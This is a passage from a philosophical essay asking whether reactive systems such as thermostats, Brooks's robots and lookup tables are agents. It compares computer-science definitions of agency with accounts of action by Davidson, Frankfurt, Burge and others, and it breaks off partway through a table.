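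Rosenschein wrote a program, Ruler, that does the designer's reasoning automatically. The designer describes the environment in logical rules and states which conditions the machine should track. The program proves what follows and produces a circuit that updates its state in a fixed time at every tick. In one of his examples, a location in the circuit holds a minimum age for a man named Fred. If one source gives 14 and another gives 18, the circuit keeps the larger number and compares it with 18 to determine whether Fred can vote. Fred's name appears in the designer's rules but nowhere in the circuit. The reasoning may be slow, but it finishes before the machine starts. In the worst case, a very fast circuit could need an exponential number of gates.

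This makes clear what it means for a machine without symbols to have information about the world. It also answers part of Clancey's objection, because although the designer supplies the words "the ground is wet", whether the bit correlates with wet ground is a fact about the robot and the garden. Brooks counted the theory among the important ideas behind the new robots because it lets an observer legitimately attribute beliefs and goals to a machine that has no symbolic data structures.

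As an account of representation, however, the theory has odd consequences. If someone puts an awning over the lawn but leaves the robot's sensor out in the rain, *a* stops carrying the information that the ground is wet, although nothing in the robot has changed. The theory also does not allow for error. If the sensor can give even one false signal, there is a possible moment when *a* is 1 and no rain is falling, so *a* never carries the information that it is raining. Normally, a representation can be wrong, as Shakey's model was after the gremlin moved a block.

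Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, developed a version in which a state only makes a condition probable. In the strict theory, if one location carries *p* and another carries *q*, the two together carry both. This does not always hold in the probabilistic version, because a condition that is very likely given the state of one part of the machine may be very unlikely given the state of the rest.

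The definition also doesn't require anything to use the information. A puddle carries the information that water has fallen, whether or not anything looks at it. K(*x*, *p*) alone is therefore a precise form of the first criterion. For *x* to be a representation in the thin sense, it must also help to determine what the machine does.

### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought even this sense was too generous. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), he considered how to keep a steam engine at a constant speed when its load and steam pressure vary. A computer could do it by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction and adjusting the steam valve. James Watt's eighteenth-century governor does it with a spindle turned by the engine. Two hinged arms with heavy balls are attached to the spindle and swing outwards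 as it speeds up. The arms are linked to the valve, so they close it as they rise and open it as they fall.

It is tempting to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. Van Gelder disagreed, partly because the two correspond only when the engine is running steadily. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, Ω the speed of the spindle, *l* the length of the arms, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *r* a constant for friction, the arms move according to

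θ″ = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r*θ′

where θ′ is how fast the angle is changing and θ″ is its acceleration. When the arms have settled, both are zero, and cos θ = *g*/(*l*Ω²). With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 48 degrees at 67 turns a minute and about 59 degrees at 76. But suppose the load suddenly drops and the spindle quickly goes from 67 to 76. For a moment the arms are still near 48 degrees. The speed determines how the arms accelerate and doesn't directly fix where they are, while the arms are already changing the speed through the valve. Van Gelder concluded that the equations describe this mutual influence fully, and that calling the angle a representation adds nothing to them.

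The delay is a poor reason to deny that the angle represents the speed. A thermometer also takes time to settle, and Allen's sonar map can be a second out of date. By the second criterion, the angle represents the speed because it varies with the speed, if a little late, and controls the valve. Van Gelder's other reason is better. If one can explain everything a device does without mentioning representation, the word adds nothing to the explanation. But this reason is harder to apply to Toto. To explain why it turned towards X and not Z, one has to mention that a certain node stands for Y and that the map contains a shorter route to Y through X. One could also predict the turn from a full list of the electrical states, but that wouldn't explain why the same turn would have been wrong if the building had been different.

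Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied to an earlier version of van Gelder's argument in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They objected that the governor's task is unusually easy, because the engine's speed acts on the arms all the time and nothing ever needs to stand in for it. They described two kinds of task that do seem to need representations. One is dealing with things that are absent, don't exist or might have happened. The other is responding to a property whose instances have little in common physically. A robot can find drink cans by looking for a certain shape, but it couldn't find valuable things that way, because they don't all share a shape, colour or weight.

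Vera and Simon give an example of the first kind. They accept that Simon's ant almost certainly has no central, permanent representation of the beach. But if someone carries a chimpanzee by a roundabout route to hidden food, in an area it knows, it later takes the most direct way back to the food. It can't see the food, and it can't be repeating its earlier movements because it has never followed that path, so it seems to need something like a map.

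Such examples show that some tasks need an internal stand-in, or something outside that does the same job, like the notes on the robot's pad. They don't show that the stand-in has to consist of recombinable symbols. Toto finds the shortest known route to a place it can't sense, which is a task of Clark and Toribio's first kind, using a network of small state machines. The governor shows little about tasks of this kind, since a steam engine running smoothly without a map is no evidence that a chimpanzee can find its food without one.

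### Which systems lack representations

If covariation with the world is enough for representation, every reactive system has representations, because its percept must vary with the world for its actions to suit the world. Requiring the state to guide behaviour as well excludes the warm motor but none of the robots.

The third criterion gives a sharper result. In a purely reactive system, strictly defined, every internal state that affects the action depends only on the current percept. Kaelbling and Rosenschein point out that a function from one location to another can lose information, since it may give the same output for different inputs, but it can't add any. So no state inside such a system can carry information that its percept lacks. The percept may carry a good deal of information about things out of view, as wet grass in the morning shows that it rained in the night. But once the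 grass is dry, the system has nothing left that could stand in for the rain. In this sense the third premise is provably true of purely reactive systems.

However, few of the famous systems are purely reactive. Toto's map, the timer in the rain example and Allen's record of its destination all stand in for things that the percept doesn't reveal. Pengi's network of gates contains no such stand-in, but the marker on a cube's stopping place is one, and it is part of Pengi if the visual system is.

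If representations have to be recombinable symbols, the premise that reactive systems lack them is true of Allen and Pengi and, with some hesitation, of Toto. It is false of the forgetful planner, which is purely reactive in the strict sense but full of symbols. The premise then needs the looser meaning of "reactive", which makes it true almost by definition. Anyone who uses it to argue that Toto is not an agent has to maintain that a robot can keep a map, have a destination on it and take the shortest known route there, and still lack the kind of representation that acting for a goal requires.

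## How computer science has defined an agent

Whether Toto has the right kind of representation matters only if the definition of an agent mentions representation, and most computer scientists' definitions do not. Franklin and Graesser collected ten definitions in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996). Three required reasoning or some knowledge of a user's goals, and the others required things such as sensing, acting, running continuously or negotiating with other programs. According to Wooldridge and Jennings, the computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI.

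### Anything that perceives and acts

The broadest of the ten definitions comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). They count anything as an agent if one can view it as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, summarises the book's five types of agent. The lowest, the simple reflex agent, applies condition-action rules to its current percept and has no memory or model of the world. The four types above it are agents with an internal model, agents that choose actions to reach a goal, agents that compare outcomes by desirability, and agents that learn.

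A simple reflex agent is purely reactive in the strict sense, so on this definition the disputed systems are agents. Only the third type and those above it use goals to choose actions. The classification is therefore inconsistent with the first premise of the argument against reactive agents, that an agent acts for goals, at least if a goal has to be something the agent itself uses. A reflex agent can even be rational by the book's standard. *Building Intelligent Agents* (Bullinaria, 2005) defines a rational agent as one that acts to be as successful as it can. A reflex agent using the 27-entry table for the Tower of Hanoi always takes the shortest route to the goal, so no planner can do better.

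Franklin and Graesser objected that Russell and Norvig's definition is too broad, because it makes every program an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Russell and Norvig might not have seen this as a problem, since they described the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. But in that case, calling a reactive system an agent means little more than that it is useful to study it as something with inputs and outputs.

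Some textbook definitions are just as broad, though they appear to require more. The textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* includes a "belief state" in every agent, but its examples start with a simple thermostat, whose belief state can hold little more than the current reading.

### An agenda of its own

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time. The agent pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. The agenda can come from the agent's designer.

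A payroll program fails Franklin and Graesser's definition because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that monitored the typing and made corrections along the way might pass. A thermostat and a bacterium both pass, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as the kind of strange result that definitions produce at the extremes. The Hanoi table also passes, because every move changes the pegs that the system senses next.

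On this account, Brooks's robot Herbert and each of its layers are also agents, because each senses and acts to perform a task. Whether something is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark.

Franklin and Graesser's classification of Herbert as an agent is weaker evidence than it seems. They based their definition on what a list of examples had in common, and Herbert was on the list. Someone who doubts that Herbert is an agent would have started from a different list. Franklin and Graesser acknowledged that they had worked this way, and suspected that all the other definitions were also based on their authors' favourite examples.

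Their paper is also slightly inconsistent. It says that every agent is "goal-oriented", meaning that it does not simply act in response to the environment, but a thermostat does only that.

### The weak and strong notions

The same phrase appears in Wooldridge and Jennings's survey, where it causes more trouble. They distinguish a weak and a strong notion of agency. An agent in the weak sense has four properties:

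- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- **Pro-activeness:** it does not simply act in response to its environment, but shows goal-directed behaviour "by taking the initiative".

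The strong notion also requires that people think of the system, or build it, using concepts they normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. In Yoav Shoham's programming language AGENT0, for example, a programmer gives each agent initial beliefs and commitments, along with rules for taking on new commitments when messages arrive.

The strong notion requires that a system be either conceived or built in mental terms, so a reactive system can qualify by how it was conceived. Rosenschein and Kaelbling specified their circuits in a logic of knowledge, which seems to be enough to meet this requirement, although the finished circuits contained no symbols.

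Taken literally, the weak notion excludes Allen because it has no language in which to communicate with other agents. This social requirement has nothing to do with representation, so it matters much less here than pro-activeness. Pro-activeness requires that agents do not simply respond to their environment, which would rule out purely reactive agents. Yet the survey presents reactive architectures as one of the main ways to build agents, and in his later textbook chapter Wooldridge writes that purely reactive agents "simply respond directly to their environment".

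Wooldridge's chapter avoids the contradiction by separating agents from intelligent agents. An agent only has to be a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act autonomously to meet its design objectives. Any control system qualifies, including a thermostat and a small program that changes an icon when email arrives. The other three properties (reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability) are required only of *intelligent* agents, and a thermostat is not one. *COMP310 Chapter 2*, a set of lecture slides (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013), describes the thermostat as a "simple (uninteresting)" agent with a delegated goal. This leaves open whether a system without an explicit goal can ever be proactive.

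### Whether an implicit goal makes a system proactive

Pro-activeness combines two requirements. The behaviour must be directed at a goal, and the system must take the initiative.

An implicit goal can satisfy the requirement about goals, if one accepts Wooldridge's account of them. He writes that even an ordinary procedure in a programming language shows goal-directed behaviour, and that its goal is whatever its programmer intends it to achieve. The procedure does not have to represent that goal. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's program GAPPS provides an unusually clear example. The designer gives GAPPS a top-level goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and GAPPS produces a circuit that pursues the top-level goal without containing a representation of it.

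*Reactive and Hybrid Architectures*, another set of Wooldridge's slides, describes a reactive system with a more interesting implicit goal. The AI researcher Luc Steels simulated robots that collect rock samples on Mars. Each robot follows five rules, and an earlier rule takes priority over a later one:

1. If there is an obstacle, change direction.
2. If carrying samples and at the base, drop them.
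3. If carrying samples and not at the base, travel up the gradient (towards the source of a signal from the mother ship).
4. If there is a sample, pick it up.
5. If true, move randomly.

A robot with nothing in view wanders (rule 5) until it finds a sample, which it picks up (rule 4). It then heads for the ship (rule 3), steering round any boulders (rule 1), and drops the sample when it arrives (rule 2). A pile of rocks grows at the ship as a result, although no rule specifies one.

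The result also depends on the ship. If a dropped sample stayed on the ground beside the robot, the robot would pick it up again under rule 4, drop it under rule 2, and repeat this forever. The ship has to take the samples in, or at least keep them out of the robot's sight. The goal is therefore implicit in the rules and the ship together, much as the cook's success in Toast depended partly on the kitchen.

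Initiative is harder to judge, because the way the rules are written can't settle it. Rule 5 looks like initiative, since the robot sets off although nothing has happened to it. But "if true" only means "otherwise" here, and the same form appears in Wooldridge's formal description of the thermostat, where the heater goes off if the temperature is all right and on otherwise. Hardly anyone would say that the thermostat takes the initiative in heating the room.

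A better test is whether a system ever starts something new while its percept stays the same. Allen does, for example when it begins a search after standing idle. This requires a timer or some other memory, so a purely reactive system can't do it, except in the weak sense of acting at random. By this test, an implicit goal and a timer are enough for pro-activeness. Allen passes and the thermostat fails, for reasons unrelated to whether they represent their goals.

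Elsewhere in the survey, Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that agents will be really autonomous and proactive only if they can generate their own goals when the situation demands it. The Mars robots can't do this, and neither can STRIPS, which plans for whatever goal its user types in. If pro-activeness means generating goals, the requirement excludes the standard deliberative agent as well as the reactive systems.

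### Beliefs and desires as a description

The survey also offers a different definition, on which an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description is in terms of beliefs and desires. This idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts sensibly on them. People do this with each other all the time. Anyone can explain that Janine took her umbrella because she believed it was going to rain, without knowing anything about her brain.

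This definition does not restrict what is inside the system, so it conflicts with the second premise of the argument against reactive agents, that acting for a goal requires internal representations. But it does require the description to be the *simplest* one, because a consistent description is too easy to find. Shoham showed this with a light switch. We can treat the switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, and treat flicking it as our way of telling it what we want. This description fits everything the switch does, but Shoham pointed out that it gains us nothing. We already have a simpler mechanical explanation, so a light switch is not an agent by this definition.

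In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy considered a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree too warm, turns it on when the room is a degree too cold, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, "the room is too cold", "the room is too hot" and "the room is OK", and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it any opinion about whether the heat is on, or any beliefs about its own beliefs.

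McCarthy maintained, partly as a provocation, that ascribing beliefs to thermostats is legitimate. He admitted that nobody needs to do this to understand a thermostat, and that the intellectual benefit is modest. One benefit is that a description in terms of beliefs covers all thermostats, however they measure temperature. It can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, the question was whether one of the thermostats mistakenly believed that something was too cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. He added that complexity is not what matters here, since cars are more complex than thermostats and it is hard to ascribe beliefs to them.

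The thermostat therefore fails the definition, because ascribing beliefs to it is legitimate but not the simplest way to describe it. Herbert fits the definition better. If someone hands it a can, an observer who assumes that Herbert wants cans and now believes it has one will correctly predict that it will take the can home. That prediction takes one sentence, whereas the mechanical explanation involves many separate behaviours. The beliefs have to be short-lived, however, because Herbert has almost no memory. A person who saw a can roll behind a desk would look behind the desk, but Herbert would soon carry on as if there had never been a can.

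One problem is that whether a system is an agent seems to depend on the observer. Wooldridge and Jennings acknowledge that the more we know about a system, the less we need to explain it in terms of beliefs. Herbert is an agent to a visitor in the laboratory, but the same robot might not be one to Connell, who programmed it and could have explained each movement by naming the behaviour that produced it. McCarthy gave a partial answer: even someone with a complete listing of a program may not know its current state, or may find that simulating it takes far too long, and will do better by asking what the program believes. This is true of large programs and probably of Herbert, but it still makes agency depend on what is convenient for someone.

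One way to avoid this problem is to measure simplicity without reference to anyone's knowledge. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses a proposal by Orseau and colleagues that a system is an agent if one can compress a record of its behaviour by stating an objective that it optimises. The Hanoi table for twenty disks has billions of entries, but "always take the shortest route to peg C" covers every one of them. On this proposal, the table is as much an agent as a planner that makes the same moves, because only behaviour counts.

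Kenton and colleagues see two faults in this proposal. First, it can't handle systems with very few possible behaviours. A thermostat with two percepts and two actions has only four possible policies, so naming its policy is already about as short as a description can get. Second, because the proposal is based only on what a system actually does, it may count things as agents that are optimal by accident. For example, a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could.

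### Whether the system would have acted differently

Kenton and colleagues instead count a system as an agent if it would have followed a different policy had its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit does count, because it would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

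Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

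and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now the experimenter changes the odds, so that the cheese is on the right with probability only 0.1, and runs enough trials for the mouse to find out. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts to go left. Its rule for choosing has changed because the consequences of its choices have changed, and this is what marks it as an agent. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a rule, would show nothing, because the mouse would have had no opportunity to learn.

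By this definition, the Hanoi table is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt when the effects of its commands change. Suppose someone rewires the arm so that every command to put a disk on C puts it on B, and vice versa. From the usual start, the table's first command is "small to C", which now puts the small disk on B. The entry for that arrangement is also "small to C", which leaves the disk on B, so the system repeats the command forever.

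The process that made the table would have adapted, however, because anyone who worked out the entries knowing about the rewiring would have exchanged B and C throughout. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the thermostat. If the heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. So the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. The training process is an agent, while a finished policy that no longer changes generally is not. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

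Counting a system together with the process that produced it is plausible when that process is training, which adapts without anyone working out the policy by hand. It is less convincing for thermostats, which people design. If a plumber picks a rock to block a pipe, the rock and the plumber together would also have adapted to a wider pipe, because the plumber would have picked a bigger rock. The combination meets the definition only because it includes a person, and everyone agrees that people are agents.

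The test doesn't separate systems that have symbols from those that don't. With its motors reversed, Allen would drive into the people it is built to avoid. But if builders opened a new corridor that shortened the way to one of Toto's landmarks, Toto would add links to its map after going through the corridor and start using the shorter route. In this respect, Toto adapts without a central symbolic model. STRIPS is harder to classify. It can't detect that its operators have become wrong, so after a rewiring it would fail just as the table does until someone corrected the add lists. That correction could count either as telling the planner about the change or as rebuilding it. Correcting a few formulas is a bit like informing a person, since the program then works out the new plans by itself, whereas with the table, the person making the corrections has to do all the reasoning.

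Toto's case also depends on whether its map counts as part of its policy. If it does, the policy has changed. If the map is only something held in memory, the policy is the same and has received a different input. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a general objection of this kind. The causal method needs a model that separates ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is, but the definition doesn't determine which are which. The method finds an agent in the mouse example when the model includes mechanism variables, but finds none in essentially the same example modelled without them. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results are relative to a choice of variables. The verdict therefore depends on how an observer models the system, though no longer on how much the observer knows.

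### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Most recent definitions are about programs built around large language models, and they disagree about reactive systems as much as the older ones did. Botti's paper argues for keeping the established terms. It keeps the simple reflex agent as the lowest kind and uses a thermostat as an example of an agent, one that "decides" whether the temperature matches its setting. But it also says that autonomy, reactivity and the other properties distinguish an intelligent agent from a program that acts in a predefined way, as a thermostat does. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) still lists the four properties of the weak notion as typical of language-model agents. *The Shadow Self* (2026) contrasts such agents with "conventional agents with fixed policies", which implies that a system with a fixed policy can be an agent.

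Other authors build in more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) requires agents to have goals, to perceive, decide and act, and "most importantly" to learn from experience. Neither a thermostat nor Allen learns anything, but then neither does STRIPS. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) writes memory into the formula for an agent's policy:

*a* ~ π(*a* | *I*, *o*, *m*)

The agent draws its action *a* from a distribution that depends on a fixed instruction *I*, the current observation *o* and whatever it has retrieved from memory, *m*. This adds an instruction to the basic loop of percept, memory and action. If the memory is empty, the system is purely reactive.

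*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent by five operations: perceiving, maintaining state, reasoning and deciding, acting, and adapting to feedback. It excludes single calls to a model and fixed scripts that don't revise their behaviour as observations change. The second exclusion doesn't apply to the Hanoi table, because its next move depends on what it senses. The table keeps no internal state, but the survey allows state to be external, and the pegs might count as external state. It is doubtful whether looking up an entry counts as reasoning.

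The most restrictive definition is in Foster (2026), *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. It requires an agent to have a goal, a memory, an interface to its environment and a *policy generator*, which works out courses of action while the system is running. One system Foster excludes is a Kubernetes operator, a program that compares the state of a group of computers with a desired state and applies known corrections when they differ. It works like a thermostat, except that it stores an explicit description of the desired state. It doesn't meet the definition because its developers fixed its policy in advance. Explicitly representing a goal is therefore not enough for Foster, and Allen doesn't meet the definition either, because its policy is also fixed.

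Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended policy generators, and reserves "agency" for the far end. Classical planners such as STRIPS don't quite qualify. They work out their actions at run time, but only within a model that engineers have written for them. The systems Foster has in mind must also find out, while acting, what their tools do and which observations matter. This standard therefore also excludes the deliberative agent that the argument against reactive systems takes as its model.

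Foster concedes that a language model, like a lookup table, is a fixed function while it runs, so the difference between them lies in how much of the behaviour the designers settled beforehand, which is a matter of degree. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, replace the yes-or-no question with a profile of five scores between 0 and 1. One of them, adaptive interaction, measures whether a system revises its strategy in response to feedback within a session, and a fixed policy scores 0 on it. The Hanoi table is an example, since it repeats its useless command after the rewiring. But they think a low profile often suits the job, and they don't use it to deny that a system is an agent.

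These restrictive definitions serve particular purposes. Foster wants a concept that helps engineers control systems whose behaviour nobody has specified in advance, and a thermostat is not such a system. That is a good reason to leave thermostats out of the discussion, but it is not evidence that earlier authors were wrong to call them agents.

The table applies the main definitions to three cases. Several verdicts are inferred from a definition's wording and are not stated in its source.

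| Definition | Thermostat or Hanoi table | Allen | Robot planning with STRIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: perceives and acts | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Franklin and Graesser: pursues its own agenda over time and affects what it senses later | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion, leaving out social ability | Not an agent, for lack of initiative | Agent | Agent, if it responds in good time |
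| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong notion, leaving out social ability | Not an agent | Agent only if people conceive of it in mental terms | Agent, if it responds in good time |
| Wooldridge's textbook chapter: acts autonomously to meet its design objectives | Agent, but not an intelligent one | Agent | Agent |
| Intentional stance: beliefs and desires give the simplest description | Thermostat not an agent; a very large table may be | Depends on the observer | Agent for most observers |
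| Kenton and colleagues: would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects | Agent only together with the process that made it | Agent only together with the process that made it | Depends on whether correcting its operators counts as informing it |
| Botti: links perception to action in pursuit of goals | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| *Agentic Large Language Models*: learns from experience | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
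| Foster: generates its policy while running, without a complete model supplied in advance | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |

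## Whether acting for a goal requires representing it

Computer scientists can define "agent" to suit the systems they are working on. Philosophers of action have mostly looked for a more general account of what distinguishes the things an agent does from the things that merely happen to it. The second premise of the argument against reactive agents, that acting for a goal requires internal representations of the goal and of the world, is part of such an account. If the premise is true of all action, Allen moves about but never acts, however its builders define "agent".

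### Acting for a reason

Kirsh reports the received view that people who act know what they are doing under some description, and that this description partly determines which action they perform. A woman who raises her arm may be waving goodbye or stretching, depending on her intention and the social setting. She need not think about the description, just as a fluent translator is not aware of matching words between two languages. But any reasonable account of the translation has to mention the translator's concepts and beliefs.

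The argument is that acting requires knowing what one is doing, which requires understanding a description of it, which in turn requires concepts, so nothing can act without concepts. This conclusion is stronger than the premise about goals requires, and it has awkward consequences. Kirsh, explaining Brooks's dissatisfaction with the view, writes that children can surely drink and swim without well-formed beliefs about liquids. Someone might still credit children with an unconscious theory of liquids, but it is hard to credit gerbils or sea lions with one. Kirsh also describes people doing a jigsaw puzzle as acting intentionally, even though perception rather than conceptual thought guides where they put the pieces.

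The philosopher Donald Davidson based his account, which dates from 1963, on reasons instead of knowledge. He thought that a man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies might not know whether he was succeeding, but would be making them intentionally if he was. Following the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument from his account to the premise is:

1. An event is an action only if it is intentional under some description.
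2. To do something intentionally is to do it for a reason.
3. Someone does something for a reason when a desire for an outcome, and a belief about how to achieve it, cause the movement in the right way.
4. Desires and beliefs are representations.
5. Therefore every action requires representations of a goal and of the world.

Step 1 allows unintended actions. If someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still an action because it is the same event as turning on the light, which was intentional. Elizabeth Anscombe, the other main source of this approach, accepted the first two steps but did not think of reasons as causes.

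The phrase "in the right way" in step 3 raises a serious difficulty. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who believes that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement, but loosening his grip is not something he does. A represented goal that causes the right movement is therefore not enough for action.

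Davidson's account also implies that only people act, because he held that action requires beliefs and desires, and that these require language. Someone who uses his account to deny that the robot Allen acts would also have to deny that a dog digging up a bone acts, or else explain how the dog can have beliefs without language.

### The argument from purpose

Vera and Simon gave a shorter argument that does without language, concepts and reasons. They wrote that the barest representation might include only the goals and some way of relating goal and situation to action, but that a purposive system can't avoid having that much. They state this as a conclusion. One way to fill in the steps is:

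1. A system acts purposively only if what it does depends on both its goal and its situation.
2. Its action can depend on both only if something inside it represents the goal, the situation and their bearing on the action.
3. Therefore purposive action requires an internal representation of the goal.

The weak step is (2), as one of Vera and Simon's own examples shows. In their rule for steering round a bend, one symbol denotes the curve and another the turn, but neither denotes the goal of staying on the road. If the rule as a whole represents that goal because following it keeps the car on the road, then every useful reflex also represents its goal, and the requirement excludes nothing. If the rule does not represent the goal, then a driver can steer purposively without representing it, at least for the length of the bend. The same dilemma applies to the Tower of Hanoi table, whose entries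 all lead to peg C although no internal state stands for peg C.

Failure seems to provide a better argument that acting for a goal requires representing it, though the argument holds only for some repairs. Vera and Simon point out that when an action does not easily achieve its goal, the system needs more detailed information about the situation to diagnose and repair the problem. To detect the problem, it apparently has to compare the result with its goal. Allen, however, got away from walls that blocked its path by starting a new search whenever it had been idle for a few seconds. A system can recover from failure without detecting it, provided its designer has anticipated how failure will affect the system's internal state.

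Driving is also a favourite example of philosophers who think that people often act without representing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such activity "skilled coping" and also lists jazz improvisation and conversation. These philosophers argue that representing every small adjustment separately would be inefficient and clumsy, and that habits and the demands of the situation explain the behaviour well enough. Defenders of the standard theory reply that an agent need not consult its beliefs consciously, and that automatic motor routines can handle the details. They add that such skills usually serve a longer-term goal, as when someone driving to work changes gear without thinking about it.

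This reply is convincing for most people most of the time. It also lets a defender of the premise treat people and robots differently, because a person's habits serve goals that the person represents, while Allen's wandering serves no further goal that it represents. But this assumes that habits count as actions only because they serve represented goals. Simple animals are a better test of that assumption than drivers, since many of them may not represent any goals.

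### Frankfurt's spider

Harry Frankfurt thought that philosophers had tied action too closely to human abilities. In *The Problem of Action* (1978) he compared a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs move in similar patterns because a boy has tied strings to them. The spider does something in the first case only, although it presumably deliberates in neither. *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, reconstructs his reasoning:

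1. A spider does some things, while others merely happen to it.
2. The same difference separates what people do from what happens to them.
3. Spiders neither deliberate nor form intentions.
4. From (1) and (3), intention can't be what makes the difference in spiders.
5. From (2) and (4), it can't be what makes the difference in people either.

According to *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Frankfurt held instead that whether movements are an action depends on whether the agent guides them, that is, controls them as they occur, whatever caused them. Control does not require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and do nothing, but is still guiding the car if ready to intervene. This also explains why the loosening of the fingers of Davidson's climber is not an action, since he has lost control of them by then.

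*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises a doubt about (3) by asking whether spiders lack intentions, and cites the review *Spider Cognition* by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. Some jumping spiders reach their prey by detours on which they lose sight of it, which looks rather like planning. Such cases are hard to settle because drives alone, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain the behavior as well as desires can. Frankfurt could use a simpler animal instead, but then it would be easier to deny that the animal acts.

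Step (2) is more doubtful. A follower of Davidson can accept that the spider does something when it walks and still hold that intentional action is a different and more demanding kind of doing. Frankfurt would then have shown that there is agency without intention, but not that intention is irrelevant to human action. Agency without intention is enough for the argument about reactive systems, because the premise is supposed to hold for every agent.

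Guidance is easy to find in machines. Allen drives away from a visitor, correcting its course as it goes, but the visitor can also pick it up and carry it across the room. The contrast between what Allen does and what happens to it is about as clear as in the spider. The same contrast appears when a bacterium swims through a pond or drifts with the current, and even when a thermostat switches a heater off or a power cut stops it.

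Frankfurt did not count every self-correcting process as guidance by the agent. A person's pupils widen in dim light, and this serves a purpose, but the movement is controlled by a mechanism inside the person rather than by the person. This distinction is hard to draw for Allen or a thermostat, because both seem to consist only of such mechanisms. A discussion of action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the spider's leg movements as having a purpose *for the spider*. The notion of guidance does not settle whether anything has a purpose for Allen.

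### Agency in whole organisms

Tyler Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, attributes "primitive agency" to organisms that are much simpler than spiders and have neither perception nor belief. For Burge, perception involves representation because it can be accurate or inaccurate, whereas the simplest organisms only register a stimulus and respond to it. They still act when the whole organism behaves in a coordinated way that serves its needs. Eating therefore counts as action, but digestion, which only part of the animal carries out, does not.

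Burge also required the behaviour to come from the organism's central behavioural capacities, not just from one of its subsystems. The standards for success are natural norms, so an animal that fails to reach food has done badly at feeding whether or not it represents feeding as its aim.

A bacterium swimming towards food fits most of this description, since the whole cell moves and needs what it moves towards. It is less clear what would count as central in a cell with no brain or even a nucleus. A thermostat has no needs and hardly any behaviour of its own. Allen moves as a whole, but its functions come from Brooks, who deliberately built it without a centre. Burge's account therefore gives at least two reasons to exclude Allen, and neither is that it lacks a model of the world.

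### A norm of the system's own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), tried to state what such an account leaves implicit. They complained that most definitions of an agent rely on undefined words such as "action" and "goal". They start from the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derive three conditions:

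- **Individuality:** the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to draw the boundary.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment.
- **Normativity:** it regulates that interaction according to a norm that comes from the system itself.

The paper applies them to several living cases. The last two rows of the table extend them to machines.

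| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
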